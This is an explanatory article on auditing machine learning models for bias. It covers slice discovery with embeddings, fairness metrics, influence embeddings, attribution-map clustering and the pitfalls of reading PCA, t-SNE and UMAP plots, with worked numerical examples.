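# Auditing model bias with embedding visualisation and slice-based explanation

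## What the audit looks for and what it works with

A bias audit checks whether a machine learning model treats some people worse than others, or fails on some kinds of case far more often than it does overall. Such a model learns from past examples to make predictions about new cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a job applicant should get an interview. The simplest audit compares the model's results between groups that are already recorded, such as women and men. Newer audits start without these groups. The auditor turns every case into a list of numbers, plots or clusters the lists, and looks for areas where bad outcomes are concentrated. The auditor then looks for what the cases in each area have in common.

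### How an average hides a group

Suppose a model misclassifies 500 of 10,000 cases, an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that 400 of the cases share some characteristic, and that the model gets 160 of those wrong, an error rate of 40%. On the other 9,600 cases it makes 340 errors, or about 3.5%. The group holds 4% of the cases and 32% of the errors, yet leaving it out would lower the overall error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell this model from one that gets 5% of cases wrong in every group.

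The 400 cases form a slice, which Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines as a set of data samples that share a characteristic. For example, photographs of vintage cars are a slice of a large image collection. "Subgroup" and "stratum" mean much the same thing.

A performance gap is the difference between a model's performance on a slice and on a comparison group, which the auditor has to specify. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on language model failures, subtracts the error rate outside the slice from the rate inside it, which gives about 36.5 percentage points in the example. Stanford AI Lab compares the slice with the model's overall performance, which gives 35. The two figures are close only because the slice is small. The gap against overall performance equals the gap against the rest of the data multiplied by the share of cases outside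 the slice, so it is half as large when the slice holds half the data.

Real gaps can also be wide. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) built a model to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care, and evaluated it on 60,998 patient encounters. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.986 overall and 0.81 among 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, which means it ranked about 1.4% of pairs wrongly overall and about 19% in this slice.

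Part of that drop may come from the measure itself, because every comparison inside the slice is between two patients who are already ill, which is harder than telling a very ill patient from a fairly healthy one. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) chose another score for ranking clusters, partly because they do not think AUROC values can be meaningfully compared between groups. The AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, while a clinic uses only one. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out that a good AUROC does not show whether the cut-off in use misses equally many sick people in each group.

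### Three kinds of finding

"Bias" covers several kinds of bad outcome, and the data an audit needs depends on which kind it looks for. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for an open-source package for measuring fairness, sorts these outcomes by the harm people suffer.

An auditor may find that the model makes more errors for some people, which Fairlearn calls a quality-of-service harm. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) cites a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems on interviews matched for age and gender. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong when the speaker was Black and 19% when the speaker was white. To find a gap like this, the auditor needs the correct answer for every case, which here is an accurate transcript.

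An audit may instead find an unequal decision rate, where the model gives one group more interviews or loans, or selects it more often for inspection, as when a risk profile selects Dutch students for checks on their grants. Fairlearn's term for such a disparity is allocation harm. The auditor can measure it without knowing which decisions were right. Often nobody knows, because an applicant the company never interviewed has no record of success or failure in the job.

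An audit may also look for harmful content. For example, a search engine may complete a half-typed query with a stereotype, or a text generator may return nothing when a user asks about female scientists of the 1800s. These outputs can't be checked against a correct answer or counted as yes-or-no decisions, so a person or another model has to judge each one. Any flaws in those judgements carry over into the audit's results.

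### Two measures of unfairness

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. A proxy is a non-sensitive feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute, as postcode often does with ethnicity. Because of proxies, deleting the sensitive column from the data does not guarantee an unbiased model. Many features that each correlate only weakly with sex can together predict it well, and a model can use them in its place.

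Let A stand for the group a person belongs to, Y for the true outcome (1 if an applicant is qualified, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it selects the applicant). Demographic parity requires the same rate of selection in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "among those for whom", so the left side is the share of group a that the model selects. The true outcome Y does not appear. Equal error rates, usually called equalized odds, bring it in:

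P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people the model selects. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified people the model selects. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

A model can meet either measure and fail the other. For example, suppose two invented models assess two groups of 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B.

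| Model | Group | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | A | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Equal selection | B | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Equal errors | A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 80% | 10% |
| Equal errors | B | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% | 80% | 10% |

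The equal-selection model satisfies demographic parity, but an unqualified person in group B is three times as likely to be selected as one in group A. The equal-errors model has the same error rates for both groups, but it selects people in group A almost twice as often as people in group B. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes equalized odds as the stricter measure, but the table shows that a model can satisfy it without satisfying demographic parity.

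The conflict follows from how selection rates are calculated. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group that is qualified, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p for group A − p for group B). In the table, the difference is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if the model is useless because it selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

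Failing one of these measures does not prove that a model is unfair. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to be admitted, although only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Differences in error rates need the same caution. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ, for instance when a disease is more common in one group. They conclude that auditors should state their causal assumptions when they report a performance gap.

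### Why comparing recorded groups is not enough

Disaggregated evaluation, the standard fairness check, compares results across recorded groups. It needs a column in the data that gives each case's group.

Datasets often lack a column for the characteristic being audited. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical imaging models go into use without records of patients' demographics, the imaging device or image quality. It proposes estimating such characteristics from the image and correcting the estimates with a small labelled set. This can fill in information the hospital didn't record, but only for characteristics that someone has already identified.

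In other cases, European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The National Law Review gives racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health as examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since loosened this restriction for bias audits. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The new rule extends this permission beyond high-risk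 systems, but auditors will still lack any data that an organisation never collected.

The hardest groups to find are those nobody thought of. Subbaswamy and colleagues reported 13 slices on which their hospital model did badly. Nine of them needed more than one feature to define, so checking one column at a time would have missed those nine. Trying every combination is possible but produces a lot to read. With 91 features, an exhaustive search over slices of at most two features had 34,716 candidates and returned 748 with poor performance. Even that search can only combine features that are in the table. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly objects that audits by recorded attribute cannot detect failures that stem from image-signal properties absent from clinical logs.

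*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its name. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unrecognised subsets, which may affect how the model trains, how well it performs and what happens to patients. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look quite different and have different consequences for the patient. Large subsets dominate the average score, and serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the subsets that the average conceals may well be the dangerous ones.

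Their evidence came from X-rays. A hip fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but 91.1% of cervical fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the last figure reflects about four misses. A model that classified limb X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with surgical hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The low result for joint disease was partly due to the labels, because the original annotators had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC was 0.87 overall and 0.77 among patients without a chest drain.

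Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets. In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses beforehand and labels the test data accordingly, so the method misses any subclass the expert leaves out. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This needs no list, but the expert can easily miss a rare subset. In algorithmic measurement, a clustering program searches for subsets and a person reviews the clusters with high error rates. Their simple version of this third method separated the chest-drain subset fairly well but did not separate the subsets in the limb X-rays. They note that the method depends on whether the important subset is separable in the numbers that the program clusters.

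### The steps of the audit

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one case, such as an image, a text or a person's record, so that similar cases lie close together. It allows an auditor to define a slice without naming it. Zhang et al. (2025) observe in *GH-ESD* that most existing methods treat a slice either as a region of the embedding space or as a combination of predefined attributes. A region needs no attribute labels, but it has no description, and much of the later work goes into supplying one.

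A full audit runs roughly as follows.

1. Embed the cases.
2. Project the embeddings to two or three dimensions to make a map, or cluster them, or do both.
3. Rank the resulting groups by outcome: error rate, decision rate or amount of harmful content.
4. Describe what the members of the worst groups share.
5. Check that the gap is real, preferably on data that played no part in the search.
6. Look for the cause.

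Olesen and colleagues end their outline of slice discovery at the ranking and treat the results as a source of hypotheses about causes. The order of the steps can also vary. *AIA²* (2026) appends the model's predictions to each embedding before clustering, so the predictions help shape the groups.

Drawing a map and clustering are separate uses of embeddings. A person can colour the points on a map by outcome and look for dark patches without clustering them, and a program can cluster embeddings of several hundred numbers that nobody plots. Olesen and colleagues tabulate nine slice discovery methods. Four of them, including the one from Oakden-Rayner's group, cluster or otherwise divide the embeddings without shortening them first. Three shorten them to one or two numbers, which an auditor could also plot. The other two shorten them to 128 numbers, which makes clustering easier but is still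 too many to plot.

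## Choosing the embedding

An audit can find a group only if the embedding it uses places the group's members near each other and away from other cases. Two embeddings of the same images may place different images close together, because one may capture what an image shows and the other how a particular model processed it.

### Six photographs, two embeddings

Suppose a model meant to recognise horses has learned to rely on a copyright tag that appears on many horse photographs. An auditor embeds six horse photographs in two ways, each of which produces two numbers per photograph. With a general image encoder, the numbers roughly track whether the scene is a riding competition and whether it contains text. With the audited model, they track the tag and the shape of a horse.

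| Photograph | Scene | Tag | General encoder | Audited model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competition | Yes | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | Recognised |
| 2 | Competition | No | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | Missed |
| 3 | Competition | No | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | Missed |
| 4 | Pasture | Yes | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | Recognised |
| 5 | Pasture | Yes | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.3) | Recognised |
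| 6 | Pasture | No | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3) | Missed |

Photographs 1 and 2 are 0.1 apart under the general encoder and 0.8 apart under the audited model. The distances are reversed for photographs 1 and 4. Clustering the general embeddings gives a competition group with two misses out of three and a pasture group with one out of three, so the auditor might suspect that competitions are the problem. Clustering the audited model's embeddings gives a tagged group with no misses and an untagged group with only misses. The general encoder records the tag in its second number, but the scene changes the first number far more than the tag changes the second.

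### The audited model's own activations

A neural network calculates its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last-layer activations are the list from which the network calculates its final scores. Olesen and colleagues found this to be the most common embedding in slice discovery. It needs no second model. Any feature that affects the scores has to affect these activations first, so a shortcut should leave a trace in them.

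However, training does little to preserve differences that don't help the network predict the label. If a model can't distinguish a faint fracture from healthy bone, it may produce nearly the same activations for both. A cluster would then mix missed fractures with healthy bones that the model classified correctly, and the cluster's error rate could look unremarkable.

The activations can also contain information the model doesn't use. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) object in *ExMap* that activations mix features relevant to the prediction with irrelevant ones. For language models, auditors sometimes separate the features first with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

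### A separate encoder

An auditor can instead embed the cases with a general model that was not used to make the predictions. For images, the usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. It places images and text in the same space, so a program can also match a cluster of images with a written description. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in using CLIP. For text, a sentence encoder places passages with similar meanings close together.

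A general encoder can pick up things the audited model was never meant to recognise. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) uses one partly because it helps to identify artefacts in medical images. But a general encoder's embeddings contain no information about the audited model's behaviour, so two similar-looking images stay close together even if the model handles them quite differently. There may also be no suitable encoder, a problem that *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo et al., 2023) raises for audio, graphs and images unlike those CLIP was trained on.

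### How an encoder can hide a group

An encoder learns from its own training data, and any gaps in what it learns carry over to the audit. Suppose its training images included few people with dark skin, so its embeddings of photographs of skin complaints capture the lighting but hardly anything about skin tone. An auditor uses it to embed 1,000 of these photographs, 100 of which show dark skin. The audited model gets 40% of those 100 wrong and 5% of the other 900.

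If the program forms ten clusters of 100 photographs by lighting, and each contains ten photographs of dark skin, then each has on average 10 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.05 = 8.5 errors. All ten clusters have about the same error rate, so comparing them does not reveal the performance gap of 35 percentage points. The risk is greatest when the encoder and the audited model learned from similar data, because the encoder may badly represent the same group on which the model fails.

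An encoder can also make a group too prominent. Li and colleagues cite studies in which medical models of images and text encoded demographic information and amplified disparities between groups. If an encoder separates women from men very strongly, it may produce a cluster of women even though the audited model's output depends on the scanner used in a women's clinic. The auditor could easily attribute the model's behaviour to sex instead of the scanner.

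An auditor can check an encoder for a known group by taking some cases from the group and counting how often their nearest neighbours also belong to it, compared with chance. The auditor can't run this check for a group they haven't thought of, which is a good reason to repeat the audit with a second embedding.

### Adding the model's predictions

*AIA²*, which appends the model's predictions to each embedding, finds weak groups in text data and generates extra training examples for them. For each text i, it takes an embedding z from a sentence encoder and a list p of the model's predicted probabilities. It scales both to length 1, which the bars below indicate, and joins them end to end:

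uᵢ = [z̄ᵢ ; α p̄ᵢ]

The number α sets the weight of the predictions. The squared distance between two texts is then

|uᵢ − uⱼ|² = |z̄ᵢ − z̄ⱼ|² + α² |p̄ᵢ − p̄ⱼ|²

At the default α of 0.1, the predictions can add at most 0.02 to the squared distance between two texts. Two texts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, already have a squared distance of 0.4. The predictions therefore mostly break ties between texts that are about equally similar in meaning.

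Even so, combining meaning and predictions seems to help. Clustering by meaning alone ignores how the model behaves, and clustering by predictions alone groups unrelated texts that happen to get the same scores. On a collection of business reviews, *AIA²* reached 80.9% accuracy in the worst-performing group with the joint embedding, 77.7% with meaning alone and 76.6% with predictions alone. On a task of finding names in text, the scores were 63.8, 62.5 and 61.8, but this advantage is less certain because the full method's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs. These figures are indirect evidence about the embedding, since they measure the model after retraining on the generated examples.

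A more direct test compared the clusters with groups recorded in the data, using a score that is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.64 for tweets grouped by disaster and 0.62 for reviews grouped by company, but only 0.27 for security documents grouped by source. Disasters and companies differ in subject matter, and a sentence encoder separates subjects easily. The test left out the dataset of hateful posts labelled by target community, because one post can target several communities, so the test doesn't show how well the method recovers demographic groups.

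Bissoto and colleagues also combine image embeddings and predictions, with an adjustable weight between them, but leave out the true diagnoses. They can therefore assign new patients to groups before anyone knows those patients' diagnoses.

### Influence embeddings

Wang and colleagues built InfEmbed around the training data. Unlike most authors, they call a slice coherent if the model gets its examples "wrong for the same reason", and they take the reason for a prediction to be the training examples that shaped it.

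An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case would change if someone removed one training example and retrained the model. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so the estimate uses gradients. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on case z responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The influence of training example t on test case z is

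I(t, z) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. A positive influence means that the training example helped, because removing it would raise the loss on z, while a negative influence means that it did harm.

A model with a million training examples would have a million influences on each test case, which is too many to cluster conveniently. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate H⁻¹ by M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, which keeps only a limited number of directions, and define the influence embedding as

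μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

In most of the experiments, the embedding μ is a list of 100 numbers. The dot product of μ(t) and μ(z), found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, approximates the influence of t on z.

InfEmbed then applies k-means, which divides the cases into k clusters so that members lie close to their cluster's centre. Take two test cases, a and b. The influence of t on a differs from its influence on b by the dot product of μ(t) and μ(a) − μ(b), which can't exceed the lengths of those two lists multiplied together. Squaring this and adding up over all training examples gives

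Σₜ [I(t, a) − I(t, b)]² ≤ C |μ(a) − μ(b)|²

where C is the same for every pair of test cases. If two cases have nearly the same embedding, the training data must have influenced them in nearly the same way. This is the sense in which a cluster of errors is wrong for the same reason.

The last layer gives a more concrete picture. If only its parameters count, the dot product of two cases' gradients is

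[(yₐ − pₐ) · (y_b − p_b)] × [xₐ · x_b]

where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, p lists the predicted probabilities and x is the last-layer activations. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a 20% probability of "dog" and 80% of "cat", so y − p is (0.8, −0.8). The first bracket is 1.28 when the other case is a dog with the same wrong prediction, −1.28 when it is a cat mistaken for a dog with equal confidence, and 0.08 when it is a dog that the model recognised with 95% confidence. If their activations are similar, the two misclassified dogs will tend to end up together.

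Because the error is part of the embedding, a slice with very low accuracy is less surprising than it looks. In a test on news articles, one InfEmbed slice contained 45 business stories that the model had all classified as world news. A confusion matrix would have revealed that mistake too. The slice becomes informative when the auditor reads the stories and notices, as Wang and colleagues did, that country names may be causing the confusion.

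"Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings" compares InfEmbed with Domino, a slice discovery method that clusters embeddings from an external encoder. The benchmark, dcbench, has 1,235 models with planted weaknesses. The score is the share of the top ten cases in a discovered slice that belong to the slice where the weakness was planted.

| Data | Method | Rare group | False correlation | Wrong labels |
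|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Medical time series | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better than Domino in eight of the nine comparisons, but the two methods also cluster differently, so the embedding may not explain all of the improvement. Yu and colleagues kept the CLIP embedding, selected slices differently and also beat Domino, by 61.1% to 52.5% on rare groups.

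On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses. PlaneSpot, which uses the audited model's last-layer activations and confidence, found 85%. But 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's. With two other clustering algorithms in place of k-means, InfEmbed found 92% and 89% of the weaknesses, which suggests that its results don't depend much on the choice of algorithm.

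InfEmbed can also list a slice's "opponents", the training examples that most worsened the model's predictions on that slice. One slice of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained clock hands, which the model apparently confuses with thin snakes. An encoder that groups pictures by subject would be unlikely to put these cases together.

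In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripe or blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images clean. Each time, the worst slice came from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents carried the added mark. Since every training image in the age group had the mark, a user could not tell from the opponents alone whether the mark or the age group caused the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the user still has to work this out. The method also requires the training data, the model's parameters and correct answers for the test cases, so an outside auditor often can't use it.

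### Maps of the pixels a model used

Pixel-attribution maps score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters these maps. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the units in the layer before, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this backwards through the model until every pixel has a share of the score.

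One of the models had learned to recognise horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the maps showed that the model relied on it. Cutting out the tag weakened the model's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so SpRAy shrinks them to a common size, clusters them and shows a person the clusters that are clearly separate. The horse photographs formed four clusters. In one the model used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it used the tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide photographs in the other. This split probably occurred because resizing the maps puts the tag in a different place for each format, so a single shortcut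 can appear as more than one cluster. SpRAy also revealed that a neural network was using the padding around the edges of aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when checking maps by hand.

Chakraborty and colleagues removed the human inspection with ExMap, which clusters the maps, uses the clusters as group labels and retrains the model to do better on its worst group. They compared it with GEORGE, which clusters last-layer activations, using the same retraining method for both. ExMap's worst-group accuracy was higher on all five single-shortcut datasets, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Its advantage was much larger on pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy was 31 points below the model's average with ExMap and 63 points below with GEORGE.

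Other researchers cluster relevance scores for the network's internal features, which indicate how important each one was. This may keep a shortcut in one cluster even when its position in the image varies. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that with either kind of score, a person still has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or a legitimate way of recognising the object.

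A pixel map also shows where the model found useful information, but not what that information was. The same cheek may be highlighted whether a model uses skin colour, wrinkles or expression. When Li and colleagues compared clusters with recorded characteristics, ExMap's clusters matched patients' age groups in 37.4% of retinal images, and clusters based on the images alone matched 37.6%. For the body location of skin lesions, the figures were 27.8% and 29.1%. ExMap did better on chest X-rays, where it matched the direction of the X-ray beam in 84.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the image-only clusters.

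SpRAy also works poorly when almost every training image contains the shortcut, because few images remain to form a contrasting cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026) used it to supply group labels for several shortcut-correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They found that it performed poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex features, but knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the groups by hand.

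## Projecting embeddings to two dimensions and reading the result

An embedding often contains hundreds of numbers, and a projection reduces them to two coordinates so that each case can be plotted as a dot. The projection can't preserve every distance between cases. At most three points on a page can all be equally far from one another, while an embedding space with several hundred dimensions can hold hundreds of such points. PCA preserves the directions in which the cases vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together.

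### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) works as follows.

1. Subtract the average embedding from every embedding.
2. Find the direction v₁ along which the cases have the largest variance.
3. Find the direction v₂, at right angles to v₁, with the largest remaining variance.
4. Plot each case x at the point (v₁ · x, v₂ · x).

The directions v₁ and v₂ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the two largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. If all the eigenvalues add up to 100 and the first two are 12 and 8, the plot shows 20% of the variance.

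PCA never increases the distance between two embeddings. Dots that are far apart on the plot therefore represent cases that are also far apart in the original space, but neighbouring dots may differ greatly in a direction that the plot leaves out.

Small groups are easy to miss in a PCA projection. If a group makes up a share p of the cases, and its average differs from that of the other cases by δ in some direction, the difference adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.25δ² for a group with half the cases but only 0.038δ² for a group with 4% of them, so PCA is much less likely to produce an axis that separates the smaller group.

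### t-SNE

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each case i, it calculates how likely every other case j is to be its neighbour:

P(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all cases k other than i, so the probabilities for each case add up to 1. The number σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user doesn't choose it directly, but chooses a perplexity ρ, and the program finds the σᵢ for which

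−Σⱼ P(j|i) log₂ P(j|i) = log₂ ρ

The left side is the entropy of the probabilities. If a case had 30 equally likely neighbours and no others, its entropy would be log₂ 30, so a perplexity of 30 gives each case roughly 30 effective neighbours. The program then averages the two directions and divides by the number of cases n, so that all pairs together add up to 1:

Pᵢⱼ = [P(j|i) + P(i|j)] / 2n

Next, it places a dot yᵢ on the plot for each case and calculates a matching set of probabilities from the distances between dots:

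Qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs of different dots. This formula falls off more slowly with distance than the exponential one. *CosMAP* (2026) explains that it gives moderately distant points more room, which relieves crowding on the plot.

Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P:

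KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ weights each pair's term in the loss, so separating close neighbours increases the loss substantially. Placing unrelated cases together increases it less, and only because the Q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for the true neighbours. The program usually stops at a layout that no small movement would improve, even if a better one exists, so different starting positions can produce different plots.

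### UMAP

Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) first links each case to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1. It then arranges the dots so that the weights v calculated from the plot match w as closely as possible. The quantity it reduces is a cross-entropy:

Σ [w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))]

The first term pulls linked cases together and the second pushes unlinked cases apart. The number of neighbours has much the same role as perplexity in t-SNE.

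### Reading the plot

The auditor can colour the same dots by error to show where the model gets cases wrong, by decision to show whom it selects, or by a sensitive attribute to show where each group lies.

Suppose a hiring model selects 30% of 2,000 applicants for interview, and 45% of the applicants are women. On a plot coloured by decision, the auditor notices a dense patch with few selected applicants. The model selected eight of the 80 people in the patch, or 10%. Colouring by sex shows that 60 of the 80 are women. The auditor opens their applications and finds that most have a gap in their employment history.

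The model selected six of the 60 women and two of the 20 men, which is 10% of each, so the patch is not strong evidence that the model marks women down. The employment gap is a more likely explanation, and it may be acting as a proxy for gender because more women than men have one. The auditor can't tell this from the colours alone.

Counting the cases in a patch is safer than estimating by eye, since dots can cover one another. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that lets the user click on a dot to list its nearest neighbours, or isolate a set of dots and rerun PCA or t-SNE on those alone.

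### A map of labels

A photo-tagging model may choose from 20,000 labels, and nobody can check every photograph for every label. *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* (Bäuerle, Turker et al., 2022) presents a tool for finding bias in models with this many labels. Each dot on the tool's map is a label, such as "boxing", rather than a photograph. The dot's colour shows whether the label occurs with a group, such as men, more or less often than expected by chance.

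In their experiments, the measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of photographs with feature x and p(x, y) is the share with both features. A score of 0 means that the two occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 means that they always occur together and −1 means that they never do.

Suppose the model labels 1% of photographs "boxing", and 40% of photographs show men and 40% show women. If the label were unrelated to sex, it would occur with each sex in 0.4% of photographs. If it instead occurs with men in 0.8% and with women in 0.1%, the scores are 0.14 and −0.20, a difference of 0.34.

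The user filters the labels by their scores or by the difference between two groups. The tool then takes a word embedding of each remaining label, projects the embeddings with UMAP and lets the user select an area of the resulting map to inspect in a table. In an example with Open Images, a large public photograph collection, Bäuerle and colleagues kept only labels that leaned strongly towards men, and boxing-related labels formed a cluster. Because the filter comes before the projection, every label on that map leans towards men. To find out whether boxing labels as a group lean that way, the user would also have to check the ones that the filter removed.

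Five software engineers and a project manager tried the tool on Open Images, and all six found related labels with similar biases. The study had no known biases to check their findings against, so it is better evidence that people can use the tool than that their conclusions are correct.

The tool doesn't show photographs, partly for privacy and partly because a small sample could mislead the user. If "boxing" rarely occurs with women, the user can't open the cases behind that patch to see whether the model is failing to recognise female boxers or the collection contains few of them.

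### Distances, sizes and densities

The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE plot are a poor guide to how different the clusters are. With σᵢ = 1, a case 10 units away has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰ in the formula for P, and a case 20 units away has a weight of e⁻²⁰⁰. Both are practically zero, so moving one cluster much further away in the original data barely changes P, the target that t-SNE tries to match. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that matching P and Q preserves local distances but restricts large-scale distortion less.

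The area and density of a cluster on the plot are also unreliable guides to how varied its cases are in the embedding. The program sets a small σᵢ where cases are crowded and a large one where they are sparse, so that each case has the same effective number of neighbours. A cluster of 200 near-identical applications could therefore cover about the same area as a cluster of 200 varied ones.

Misreading these features can do harm when the colours show a sensitive attribute. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a UMAP plot, coloured by self-reported race, from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The plot appeared to show clearly defined clusters, and critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined. The paper attributes the apparently sharp boundaries to UMAP.

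### The same plot from different data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly the data are clustered. The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged.

Suppose cases in the same cluster are 1 apart and cases in different clusters are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 to each gives 97 and 100, so the distances become about 9.85 and 10. Cases in different clusters were twice as far apart as cases in the same cluster, and now they are only about 1.5% farther apart.

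Adding 96 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of P(j|i) and every term in its denominator by e^(−96/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels out. With 2σᵢ² = 1, for instance, a neighbour in the same cluster is still e³, or about 20, times as likely as one in the other cluster. The entropy doesn't change, so the program chooses the same σᵢ. It then has the same P to match and can produce exactly the same plot.

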